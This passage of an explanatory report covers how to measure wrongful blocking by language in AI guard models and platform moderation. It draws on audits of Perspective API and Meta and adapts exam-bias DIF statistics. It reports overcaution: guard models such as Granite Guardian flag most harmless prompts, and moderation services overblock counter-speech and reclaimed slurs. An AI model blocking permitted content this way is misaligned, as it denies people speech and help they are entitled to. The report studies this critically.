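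Part of the explanation is that BabelSafe defines harm by specific legal rules, and these three models judged each item without seeing the rule. The model gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which received the rule, flagged 27% of the simple harmless queries and missed only 6% of the harmful ones. The labels are also imperfect. Zhao and colleagues kept an item when at least four of five language models agreed on its label, and human annotators then agreed with 88% of the labels on simple queries and 83% on complex ones.

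The false positive rates in BabelSafe combine all 13 settings, so they don't show whether languages differ. Zhao and colleagues report results by language for their own guard model, BabelGuard-7B, but only as F1 scores. F1 combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On simple queries, the model scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in every setting. That suggests fairly even performance overall, though two languages can have similar F1 scores and different false positive rates.

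In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) compared guard models from their company, Exstill, with four public ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 score of 75.8 out of 100 on English prompts and 56.3 on prompts in French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. The English benchmarks differ from those for the other languages, and F1 scores do not show whether the model missed more harmful prompts or flagged more harmless ones.

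The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was tested on two sets of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. It flagged 23.8% of the prompts in one set and 82.2% in the other, which again shows how much the share of harmless prompts flagged depends on the prompts chosen. These results are not split by language.

Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, provide enough detail to separate the two kinds of error. They tested guard models on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts that native speakers translated and adapted into 28 languages, along with harmless ones. They published accuracy, precision and recall (precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall the share of harmful prompts caught). Together, these three numbers imply a false positive rate:

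| Guard model | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 73% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, "Controversial" counts as safe | 65% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 61% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, "Controversial" counts as unsafe | 17% | 29% |
| Granite Guardian | 7% | 61% |

In four of the six rows, the filter lets most toxic prompts through and rarely flags a harmless one. Bai and colleagues conclude that guard models often flag too little outside English. The figures are consistent with that, but they combine all the languages without a separate English result, so they do not show that the same models flag more in English. The researchers were also comparing these models with their own.

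Classifiers can still overblock multilingual text. Granite Guardian flagged about six in ten harmless prompts, and Qwen3Guard's rate again depended on which labels count as a block. An operator who counted "Controversial" as unsafe for only some languages would create a large disparity between languages, even if the model had no fault.

### What audits of commercial services have found

Perspective API scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and news sites and online platforms have used it to moderate comments. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found in *Toxic Bias* that it scored German text unusually high. They collected the scores in 2022 and 2023, so the results describe the service as it was then.

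In a sample of 2.7 million tweets from eleven European countries, the median score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. This gap alone doesn't establish language bias, because German-speaking users could have been ruder. However, machine-translating German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English lowered their median score from 0.132 to 0.012. Italian tweets about the same subject scored almost the same before and after translation.

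Machine translation might have removed swear words or slang from the German tweets. To check, Nogara and colleagues translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, so that any softening would affect both versions. They report similar results but don't give the figures.

Repeated scores for German tweets also suggest a technical fault. More than a tenth of these tweets received one of a few scores, identical to eight decimal places, and no other language showed this pattern. Umlauts don't explain it, because German tweets without them showed the same pattern, and the researchers could not trace it to particular words either.

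The median scores for the vaccine tweets in both German and English translation are far below 0.7, the removal threshold that Perspective recommended, so the typical German tweet would not have been removed. But a platform using that threshold would have removed about ten times as many of the tweets in German as in English translation.

Nogara and colleagues also report that the German excess grows with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9. Part of this correlation arises because the excess is the German score minus the English score, so a tweet with an unusually high German score for any reason will also tend to show a large excess.

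The main limitation in measuring overblocking is that nobody had labelled the tweets as harmless, so some of the extra removals in German might have been correct, with the English scores too low. The researchers also tested summaries from about 12,000 Wikipedia pages that exist in both languages, which are almost certainly harmless. German scored higher there too, but nearly all the scores were close to zero, so few summaries would have come near a removal threshold. The study is therefore strong evidence that the scores were not comparable between German and English, but weaker evidence about how many harmless German posts a platform would have removed.

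*From One to Many* (2024), a study of how to make language models produce less toxic text, found a similar shift in a smaller check. The researchers translated 50 clearly toxic English sentences into five languages. Average Perspective scores were higher in German and Portuguese, and 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher in Portuguese than in English, a split that chance would rarely produce. But a higher score for a toxic sentence is not a mistake, so this result concerns whether scores are comparable across languages rather than false positives.

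The broadest audit of commercial services, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), compares social groups and kinds of speech rather than languages. It sent five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, including Perspective. All the services overblocked reclaimed slurs, content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and speech that opposes hate, and all missed implicit hate. They often relied on words that name a group, as HurtLex does.

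OpenAI has since introduced a newer moderation model, omni-moderation, which Zhao and colleagues included in BabelSafe. The model flagged almost none of the harmless queries, but it also caught only 1% of the simple harmful ones and none of the complex ones. It did much better on older multilingual benchmarks, with an average F1 of 0.57, so BabelSafe's legal rules probably fall outside the categories it covers. Its low false positive rate on BabelSafe is therefore little evidence that it avoids overblocking.

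## What have audits of online platforms found about wrongful removals by language?

Audits have found signs that large platforms wrongly remove more content in some languages than in others, most clearly in Arabic on Facebook and Instagram. But none of the audits discussed here gives a false positive rate for any language, because outside researchers can rarely see removed posts and nobody checks most of the posts that stay up. Tests on fixed items, like the one by Sabadin and colleagues, avoid this problem but don't show how a platform's filters and human reviewers treat real posts.

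### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into an armed conflict between Israel and Hamas. Civil society organisations complained that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was restricting Palestinian speech. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, called for an independent examination, and Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR (2022) interviewed Meta's staff and affected users and examined individual removals. It also had access to Meta's internal data on Arabic and Hebrew moderation cases from Israel and Palestine, which outside researchers rarely get.

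BSR found that Meta made more wrongful removals per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, while violating posts stayed up more often in Hebrew. Both kinds of error occurred in both languages.

BSR published no error rates because Meta's data did not meet the standard for formal disclosure. There was also no data on how much content in each language broke the rules, so even the internal figures could not show whether Meta's system was more likely to remove a harmless Arabic post than a harmless Hebrew one.

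A per-user figure cannot settle this, because it depends on how many harmless posts each user writes as well as on the false positive rate. Suppose that each language has 100,000 users. Arabic speakers write ten harmless posts each about the conflict, Hebrew speakers write four each, and the platform wrongly removes 1% of these posts in both languages. Arabic speakers then have 10,000 posts wrongly removed and Hebrew speakers 4,000, so the per-user figure is two and a half times as high in Arabic although the false positive rate is the same.

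Unequal treatment is still plausible because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so this kind of tool could produce false positives only in Arabic. BSR thought that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the classifiers learned from the decisions of human reviewers who may not have understood it. BSR listed classifier errors and the poor matching of reviewers to dialects as possible causes for Meta to investigate.

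Some of the difference came from the policy itself. Meta banned praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups, which is partly based on US terrorism lists. Hamas is on the list and governed Gaza, so Palestinians could break the rule by praising what their own government did in office, and Meta would be correct under its policy to remove those posts.

The blocking of #AlAqsa, by contrast, was a clear mistake. A worker at one of Meta's contractors took terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade and added the hashtag to a block list. Posts that used it then stopped appearing in search results, even though people widely used it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

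In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) reports that in November 2024 it launched a system that detects the dialect of Arabic posts and sends them to reviewers who are likely to understand it. The company expects this to reduce errors, but it gives no error rates from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether errors have fallen.

### When the rule itself is too broad

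The Arabic word "shaheed" is often translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of accidents, wars and terrorist attacks, and as a personal name. Meta used to treat the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, and removed such posts even if they were news reports. Meta believes the word has probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

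The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024), an opinion that Meta had requested, describes two ways in which this rule removed too much:

- It covered posts that praised nobody. If a resident complained about the state of a road named after a listed person and used the honorific, Meta's rule required removal.
- It encouraged mistakes about posts that the rule allowed. Someone might call a relative killed in a terrorist attack "shaheed" and condemn the attackers by name. This broke no rule, but a reviewer or classifier could easily connect the word with the wrong person.

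Only the second is overblocking as defined earlier, because the first follows the stated policy. An audit that labelled posts according to Meta's rules would therefore miss much of what Arabic speakers complained about. The ban also applied to "martyr" and its translations, so the rule was formally the same in English, but it affected Arabic speakers more because "shaheed" has a wider range of ordinary uses.

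The Board commissioned an analysis of more than 12,000 public posts using the word after the Hamas-led attacks of October 2023. Only two supported Hamas. Nearly all the uses described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any listed person or group.

This is good evidence that the word is usually harmless, but the researchers could see only posts that were still online. If many users had praised Hamas and Meta had removed all their posts, the sample would have looked much the same. The sample also contains none of the harmless posts that Meta removed, so it cannot be used to estimate the false positive rate.

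The majority of the Board wanted to end the blanket ban. A minority preferred to keep it or to relax it less, and some of them argued for caution because nobody had adequate data on the harm linked to the word or on the number of excessive removals.

Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, the company's page on this policy advisory opinion, records that in July 2024 it agreed to change the rule in full. Under the new rule, Meta may remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intent to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. The complaint about the road would now be allowed, so removing it would count as overblocking. Anyone comparing error rates before and after the change would have to label each post by the rule in force when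 it appeared.

The Board also asked Meta to publish classifier performance data that people could compare across languages or regions. Meta replied that it did not expect to share such a breakdown.

### What users report in four other language communities

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares studies of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the researchers asked 562 frequent social media users whether a platform had ever removed or restricted their content.

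| Language group | People surveyed | Reported a removal or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 57.8% |
| Quechua | 161 | 42.2% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41.4% |
| Kiswahili | 143 | 22.4% |

The gap between Tamil and Kiswahili is too large to be due to chance if the respondents were typical of their communities. They may not have been, because local digital rights groups distributed the survey, and people who have lost posts may be more willing to answer it. The survey also had no English-speaking group for comparison.

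Even with a perfect sample, the percentages would not give a false positive rate, because they count people rather than posts and include correct removals. Someone who posts every day has more chances to lose a post than someone who posts once a month. Kiswahili speakers often said they had probably broken the platform's rules, while Tamil speakers mostly suspected an attempt to silence them, but neither explanation shows whether the removals were correct.

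The Quechua figure is especially hard to interpret because some respondents post only in Spanish. Some users told the researchers they chose Quechua over Spanish because platforms often did not moderate it. If they are right, Quechua text may have a lower false positive rate than Spanish text, even though many Quechua speakers report removals.

The interviews better explain how mistakes happen. In *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) found that contractors in Nairobi hired only Kenyans to review Kiswahili from across East Africa. The word "shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania but usually means "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan reviewer could misread a friendly Tanzanian message. Such misreadings could plausibly cause false positives within what an audit would normally treat as one language.

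Bhatia and Elswah (2025) interviewed 17 people, including users, moderators and company staff, for *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*. Some users had lost posts containing old newspaper clippings about the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group defeated in Sri Lanka in 2009 that some platforms still class as terrorist. As with "shaheed", we would need the exact policy to know whether these removals were errors or correct applications of a broad rule. Tamil speakers also complained of feeds full of unmoderated abuse. Both complaints could be true if moderators and filters are bad at telling harmful Tamil posts from harmless ones.

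Users also change how they write to avoid removal. In *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) describes people leaving the dots off Arabic letters, replacing letters with numbers or avoiding certain words. Participants in her focus groups said they thought twice before posting. If enough people adapt in these ways, wrongful removals fall even though the filter hasn't improved, and an audit of later posts would underestimate how often the filter wrongly removes ordinary writing.

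### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish some of the information that these audits lacked. Under Article 15, they must report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Under Article 42, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by official language of the member states.

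But the Act doesn't define "error", and the choice of definition can change which language looks worse. Suppose a platform processes 100,000 posts in each of two languages, A and B. In both, its filter removes 1% of harmless posts and 80% of harmful ones, but B has more harmful posts.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 99,000 | 95,000 |
| Harmful posts | 1,000 | 5,000 |
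| Harmless posts removed | 990 | 950 |
| Harmful posts removed | 800 | 4,000 |
| Mistakes as a share of removals | 55% | 19% |
| Correct decisions as a share of all posts | 98.8% | 98.1% |

The filter is equally strict in both languages, but it looks almost three times as bad in language A if the platform defines its error rate as the share of removals that were mistakes, and slightly better in A if the platform reports the share of all decisions that were correct. The Oversight Board's request to Meta for precision and recall had a similar weakness, because these two figures don't determine a false positive rate unless one also knows what share of posts are harmful.

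Measured error rates also depend on how a platform decides that a removal was a mistake. Meta audits its human reviewers by having other staff check their decisions, and it reassesses many of its classifiers against human decisions. If the checkers misread a dialect in the same way as the original reviewer, they will count a wrongful removal as correct. Meta also deliberately sends reviewers content that its classifiers handle badly, so an error rate measured on that content would not represent all posts.

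The language breakdown would not have helped most of the communities discussed above, because Arabic, Hebrew, Tamil, Kiswahili and Quechua are not official languages of any EU country. Platforms therefore do not have to report on them separately, even though many people in Europe speak Arabic. Meta told the Oversight Board that it was working on accuracy measures that this law does not require, but by location instead of language. A figure for Belgium, for example, would combine posts in French, Dutch and Arabic.

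### Can successful appeals reveal wrongful removals?

A common substitute for an error rate is the share of appealed removals that the platform reverses. It is easy to calculate, but it depends on who appeals. The invented example below has three languages with the same number of harmless posts. In each, the platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts and correctly removes 4,000, and the staff who handle appeals always decide correctly.

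| | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Removals reversed | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Reversals as a share of all removals | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrongful removals never reversed | 600 | 900 | 900 |

The platform makes the same mistakes in all three languages. In B, fewer of the wronged users appeal than in A, and the share of appeals that succeed drops from 50% to 20%. In C, all users appeal less often than in A, so the success rate stays at 50%, but reversals fall from 8% to 2% of all removals. An auditor who relied on reversals as a share of removals would conclude that the platform makes four times as many mistakes in A as in C, although more of C's users are left with a wrongful removal.

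Wrong decisions on appeal distort the figures further. If the staff handling appeals in language A miss half of the wrongful removals, the success rate of those appeals falls from 50% to 25%. The platform's error rate in language A then appears to have halved, even though the platform is serving those users worse.

Appeal rates probably differ by language. Elswah and colleagues report that platforms often don't translate their policies, or translate them infrequently, which makes it harder for users to understand a removal and challenge it. Distrust may also discourage appeals. About 61% of the Maghrebi Arabic speakers surveyed did not trust platforms with their content, and someone who believes a removal was political may see little point in asking the same company to reconsider. The CDT studies did not measure appeal rates, so the size of any difference is unknown.

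BSR found that when Meta wrongly removed a post in May 2021, the user could also receive a strike, a penalty that made the account or its posts less visible. A successful appeal cancelled the strike, but users who did not appeal kept it. At the time of BSR's review, Meta did not notify users when it reduced the visibility of their content, so many would not have known there was anything to appeal.

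## How can a test for biased exam questions be applied to a safety filter?

An auditor can apply DIF to safety filters in two ways. In a many-filter design, the auditor runs the same prompts in several languages through many filters and looks for prompts with unusual results in one language. In a single-filter design, the auditor runs many texts through one filter and checks whether it treats equally severe texts differently depending on their language. Zhang and colleagues' study of language models has a many-filter design. The single-filter design is adapted from a method for checking automated decisions about school pupils, and it is better suited to studying overblocking.

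### How DIF developed

After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers began to study whether exams and hiring tests discriminated by race. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the idea behind DIF to a 1968 study by Cleary and Hilton, who tested whether the gap between racial groups varied from one exam question to another. In 1979 Scheuneman supplied the definition that became standard. By that definition, a question is unbiased if:

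P(Y = 1 | θ, G) = P(Y = 1 | θ)

Here Y = 1 means a correct answer, θ is the candidate's ability and G is the candidate's group. The left side is the probability of a correct answer given both ability and group, and the right side is the probability given ability alone. If the two are equal at every level of ability, the question has no DIF, because knowing a candidate's group doesn't help predict whether they answer correctly once we know their ability.

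DIF can use the total score as a proxy for ability, which made it much more practical than earlier checks, which compared exam scores with later results such as university grades. DIF analysis is now routine for American tests such as the SAT and GRE. Experts review the questions it flags and may rewrite or drop them.

Researchers also use DIF to check translated exams. Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999), in *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews*, compared English- and French-speaking pupils on a Canadian province's maths and social studies exams. They flagged questions with three statistical methods, then tried to identify the problem with each one. Allalouf and colleagues (1999), cited in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), attributed DIF in translated aptitude tests to changes in linguistic difficulty, question format and cultural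 familiarity.

But pupils who take an exam in different languages often also differ in schooling and culture, so DIF between them may not be caused by the translation. Gokce, Berberoglu and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these influences in TIMSS 2015, an international maths and science study with 57 countries and 43 languages. They compared countries that share a language, language groups within the same country, and groups that differ in both country and language.

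### Two ways to carry the method over

The table shows what takes the place of each part of an exam.

| | Exam | Many-filter design | Single-filter design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent | Candidate | Filter | Text |
| Item | Question | Prompt | The filter's decision |
| Group | Candidates who took one language version | One language version of the prompts | Texts in one language |
| Matching variable | Ability, usually the total score | Strictness, such as the number of other prompts blocked | Severity, as rated by native speakers |
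| DIF means that | equally able candidates do better in one language | equally strict filters block the prompt more often in one language | the filter blocks equally severe texts more often in one language |

The many-filter design resembles an exam more closely. Zhang and colleagues treated 61 language model configurations as the candidates and 315 prompts, each in ten languages, as the questions. Because most of the prompts were harmful, the measured trait was a model's general tendency to respond safely. To study overblocking, an auditor would use harmless prompts instead and measure strictness.

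If equally strict filters block a prompt far more often in Thai than in English, the translation may be bad, or a word in it may have a violent second meaning in Thai. Finding such prompts helps repair a test set and identify subjects that filters generally handle badly. It is weak evidence about any particular filter, which may well behave normally on a prompt that most others block.

A platform operator usually has one filter and wants to know whether it blocks harmless Spanish texts more often than equally harmless English ones. The operator can test this with a single-filter design, which treats the filter's decision as the only test item and the texts as the candidates.

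Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, describe the general form of this approach. They match people on a "fair attribute", something that may legitimately influence a decision, and check whether the algorithm still treats groups differently. Their example is an algorithm that recommends which American kindergarten pupils should repeat a year. Using data on 11,532 children, they matched pupils on a summary of their maths, reading and general knowledge scores, then compared groups by gender, race, ethnicity and poverty.

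The result depended on the algorithm's threshold. When it recommended repeating the year for every pupil with a predicted probability of at least 0.25, pupils with similar scores received different recommendations depending on their gender, race or ethnicity. At thresholds above 0.4 the tests found no such differences, but a higher threshold also means fewer recommendations to repeat the year, which makes differences harder to detect. An auditor should therefore test a moderation classifier at the threshold the operator uses, and a guard model with the labels the operator counts as a block.

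Suk and Han did not study languages or safety filters. For a filter, the fair attribute is severity, which is harder to measure than school performance.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

A filter should block more texts as severity rises. If we plot its block rate against severity separately for each language, the curves coincide when there is no DIF. Suppose native speakers sort texts into five severity levels, where levels 1 to 3 are harmless and levels 4 and 5 violate the policy. The invented block rates below are for two filters that behave identically in English.

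| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters, English | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Filter A, Spanish | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| Filter B, Spanish | 25% | 37% | 50% | 63% | 75% |

Filter A shows uniform DIF, which means that the ratio of the odds of a block in Spanish to the odds in English is the same at every level. The odds are the probability of a block divided by the probability of no block. At level 1 they are 1 to 9 in English and 1 to 3 in Spanish, and at every other level they are also three times as high in Spanish. The Spanish curve has the same shape as the English one but reaches each block rate one level earlier. The gap between the two block rates rises from 15 to 25 percentage points, then shrinks to 6 as both rates approach 100%.

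Filter B shows non-uniform DIF. Its Spanish curve is flatter and crosses the English one at level 3. It blocks more of the mildest texts in Spanish than in English but fewer of the harmful ones, so Spanish speakers get more overblocking and less protection. If the test set has the same number of texts at every level, the overall block rate is 50% in both languages, so comparing totals would not reveal the difference.

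The two filters need different remedies. If filter A produces scores, a higher threshold for Spanish could correct its bias. This would not help filter B, which is worse at telling harmful from harmless texts in Spanish, because a higher threshold would make it miss even more harmful ones. An auditor who tested only harmless texts would see just the first three columns and could easily overlook this problem, so a study of overblocking should also include harmful texts.

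In a many-filter design, each prompt has a curve for each language, showing how often filters of increasing strictness block it. Uniform DIF means that filters block the prompt more often in the same language at every level of strictness. If the DIF is non-uniform, the size of the difference, and perhaps its direction, depends on how strict the filters are.

### What should the auditor hold equal?

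The choice of matching variable determines what counts as unequal treatment. Comparing the false positive rates of two languages matches texts only crudely, by comparing harmless texts with other harmless texts. This is not enough on its own, because harmless texts also differ in severity.

Ideally, a test compares texts that are identical except for the group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, came close to this in English. They filled 421 sentence templates from HateCheck with the names of seven social groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants, and had four language models judge the resulting sentences. For each group, they compared a model's error rate with its average error rate for the other six groups on the same templates.

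Matching largely removed the apparent differences in false positives, which had come mostly from sentences with reclaimed slurs. The suite contains such sentences for only some of the groups. Two of the models still missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Matching can therefore remove one gap and confirm another in the same data. However, only 96 of the templates were harmless, so a small difference in false positives could have gone unnoticed.

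Nobody can do the same across languages, because translation changes every word. An auditor has to rely on people's judgements of severity, and errors in those judgements can create DIF where there is none. Recall the invented filter that blocks 5% of mild texts and 40% of borderline ones in both English and Spanish. The English set has 160 mild and 40 borderline texts, and the Spanish set has the reverse. Now suppose the raters put one text in five into the wrong group. The expected block rates become:

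| | Texts rated mild | Texts rated borderline |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.1% | 22.5% |
| Spanish | 22.5% | 37.9% |

The filter now appears to be three times as strict with mild Spanish texts, although it treats the two languages identically. This happens because half of the Spanish texts rated mild are really borderline, compared with 6% of the English ones. Using several raters per text reduces this error. Choosing texts so that both languages have a similar mix of severity also helps, because rating mistakes then affect both about equally.

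Raters in one language may also be harsher than those in another. If Spanish raters give higher severity ratings than English raters would give equivalent texts, a fair filter will seem too lenient in Spanish. Bilingual raters who judge texts in both languages can reveal such a difference. Exam researchers have used a similar check, described in *Using bilingual respondents to evaluate translated-adapted items* (Sireci and Berberoglu, 2000). The check is useful but not conclusive, because bilingual people may not judge texts quite as other speakers do.

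An auditor may need to match texts on more than severity. If a filter blocks the English request to "kill" a Python process but passes the German version, which has no violent word, an audit that matches only on severity will count this as a difference between the languages. That is the right result if the auditor wants to measure what users experience. To find out whether the filter reacts more strongly to violent words in English, the auditor would also have to match texts on whether they contain such a word. Suk and Han's framework allows several matching variables at once.

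Another filter's scores are a poor substitute for human ratings. If both filters overrate the severity of Spanish texts, matching on those scores will hide the bias the auditor is looking for.

Matching is difficult for a different reason in a many-filter design. An exam candidate normally sits the exam in one language and has one total score, while a filter can be lenient in English and strict in Dutch. Dhar and colleagues point out that the language itself affects how well a language model performs, so it is unclear what matching models on ability means.

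Suppose a filter blocks 10 of 100 harmless prompts in English and 30 in Dutch. If the auditor compares the filter's Dutch results with its own English results, many of the Dutch prompts will seem to be blocked too often. The auditor could instead compare the Dutch results with the English results of a filter that blocks 30 prompts in English. Only prompts that are unusual by Dutch standards will then stand out, but the comparison will no longer show that the first filter is stricter in Dutch. Measuring that difference requires further assumptions, usually about anchor items, which are prompts that the auditor assumes behave alike in every language.

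A single-filter design does not have this problem, provided the severity ratings mean the same thing in both languages. The ratings do not depend on the filter, so the design will detect a filter that is stricter with every Dutch text.

### Paired data

Few people can take an exam equally well in two languages, so exam researchers mostly compare different people. Some have used bilingual candidates instead. For example, in *Linking Scores from Tests of Similar Content Given in Different Languages*, Cascallar and Dorans (2003) used a bilingual group to relate SAT scores to scores on a Spanish-language admissions test. Comparing languages is much easier with filters, because an auditor can run any filter on every language version of a text. The comparison is then free of the differences in schooling or background that can exist between two groups of candidates.

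The results are then paired, and the analysis should account for this. Suppose a filter blocks 12 of 100 harmless English texts and 20 of their Spanish translations. If the two sets of texts were unrelated, chance could easily explain the eight-point gap. But suppose 11 texts are blocked in both languages, one only in English and nine only in Spanish. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to one only about 2% of the time, so the same totals are now fairly good evidence of a difference.

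Each text and its translation also form a matched pair, which reduces the need for exact severity ratings. This works only if the translation is as severe as the original, so native speakers still have to check each translation.

### Dependent observations and small numbers of filters

Most DIF tests assume that respondents are independent of one another, as exam candidates usually are if they don't copy from each other. Two versions of the same language model violate this assumption.

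Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations came from only 16 models, made by five companies. They ran most of the models at four randomness settings, and configurations of the same model had nearly identical estimated levels of safety. They also ran every prompt ten times, for a total of about 1.9 million responses. That many responses can measure the 16 models precisely, but they are no substitute for testing more models. When the researchers repeated their analysis with one configuration per model, the ranking of the models hardly changed.

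The repeated runs were still useful, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In a simulation where a single trait governed all responses, the main factor accounted for 24% of the variation with one run per prompt and 73% with ten. An auditor should average repeated runs into one result per filter and prompt, or use a statistical model that allows for the repetition.

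Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In Wang and Song's test, all four models misclassified the same sentence 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors involved abuse of individuals, which the models tended to classify as hate speech but which was not labeled that way in the test suite. When many filters block the same text labeled harmless, the label may be wrong.

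Even if the filters are unrelated, there may be too few of them. Testing organisations set minimum sample sizes for DIF analysis, which Zwick (2012) reviews in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*. In a many-filter design, the sample size is the number of filters. When Zhang and colleagues matched configurations on their total scores, one standard test gave no result for about 32% of prompt-language combinations, because too few configurations had comparable scores in both languages. Dhar and colleagues found just over 100 models for their study of maths and general knowledge questions, but only by using small open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The five filters in Sabadin and colleagues' study would be far too few for this design.

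In a single-filter design, the sample size is the number of texts. An auditor can add more texts, but this requires more severity ratings. Texts can also depend on each other, especially if they share a template. Sabadin and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole templates. They repeatedly drew a random selection of templates, with all the sentences from each, and recalculated the result. The spread of these results shows how uncertain the original figure is. With translated texts, each draw should also keep all language versions of a template together to preserve the pairing.

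## How are the Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression tests calculated?

Both tests compare the odds of a block in two languages among texts of the same severity. The Mantel–Haenszel test makes the comparison separately at each severity level and combines the results into one odds ratio. Logistic regression fits a curve of block probability against severity for each language and tests whether the curves differ. The two tests usually give the same result for uniform DIF, but the Mantel–Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF.

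In this invented example, an auditor runs one filter on 1,000 English and 1,000 Arabic texts. The policy allows all of them, so every block is a false positive. Native speakers have rated each text as mild, moderate or borderline.

| Severity | English blocked | Arabic blocked | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 of 500 (2%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 2.58 |
| Moderate | 40 of 400 (10%) | 72 of 400 (18%) | 1.98 |
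| Borderline | 30 of 100 (30%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 1.91 |
| All texts | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%) | 222 of 1,000 (22.2%) | 3.28 |

The odds ratio is the odds of a block in Arabic divided by the odds in English. Across all texts, it is (222 ÷ 778) ÷ (80 ÷ 920), or 3.28. This is higher than at any single level because the Arabic sample has three times as many borderline texts, which the filter blocks most often in both languages.

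### The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio

Mantel and Haenszel published their method in 1959 for studies of disease, where researchers needed to compare patients with similar healthy people. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied it to exam questions.

For each severity level, the auditor calculates two products and divides each by the number of texts at that level:

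| Severity | Arabic blocked × English passed ÷ texts | Arabic passed × English blocked ÷ texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 15 × 490 ÷ 800 = 9.19 | 285 × 10 ÷ 800 = 3.56 |
| Moderate | 72 × 360 ÷ 800 = 32.40 | 328 × 40 ÷ 800 = 16.40 |
| Borderline | 135 × 70 ÷ 400 = 23.62 | 165 × 30 ÷ 400 = 12.38 |
| Sum | 65.21 | 32.34 |

The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is the first sum divided by the second, 65.21 ÷ 32.34 = 2.02. It is a weighted average of the three odds ratios in the first table, with more weight given to levels with more data. A filter without DIF would have a ratio of about 1.

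To get a confidence interval, the auditor first takes the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which gives 0.70. A standard formula gives a standard error of 0.15 for this logarithm, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 1.00. Exponentiating these limits gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 1.50 to 2.71.

The accompanying significance test compares the number of blocked Arabic texts with the number we would expect if language made no difference. The filter blocked 25 of the 800 mild texts, and 300 of those 800 were Arabic, so we would expect 9.4 of the blocked texts to be Arabic. The expected numbers for the other levels are 56 and 123.75, which brings the total to 189, but the filter blocked 222 Arabic texts. If language made no difference, an excess of 33 or more would occur only a few times in a million. This calculation, like the interval, assumes that the texts are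 independent, so an auditor whose texts share templates would need a wider interval.

An odds ratio of 2.02 does not mean that the filter is twice as likely to block an Arabic text. At the borderline level it blocks 45% of Arabic texts and 30% of English ones, or 1.5 times the rate. Dorans and Holland describe a companion method, standardisation, which ETS uses to describe the size of DIF. Here the auditor would apply the English block rates to the Arabic mix of texts: 2% of 300, 10% of 400 and 30% of 300. That comes to 136 blocks, or 13.6%. The more severe Arabic sample therefore accounts for 5.6 of the 14.2 percentage points in the raw gap, and 8.6 points remain after matching. The 8.6-point gap is easier to explain to an operator than an odds ratio, though it depends on which language's mix the auditor uses.

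If the Arabic texts were translations of the English ones, each pair could be its own level. Pairs with the same outcome in both languages would then add nothing to either sum. In the earlier example of paired data, nine texts were blocked only in Spanish and one only in English, so the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio would be 9.

### The A, B and C classes

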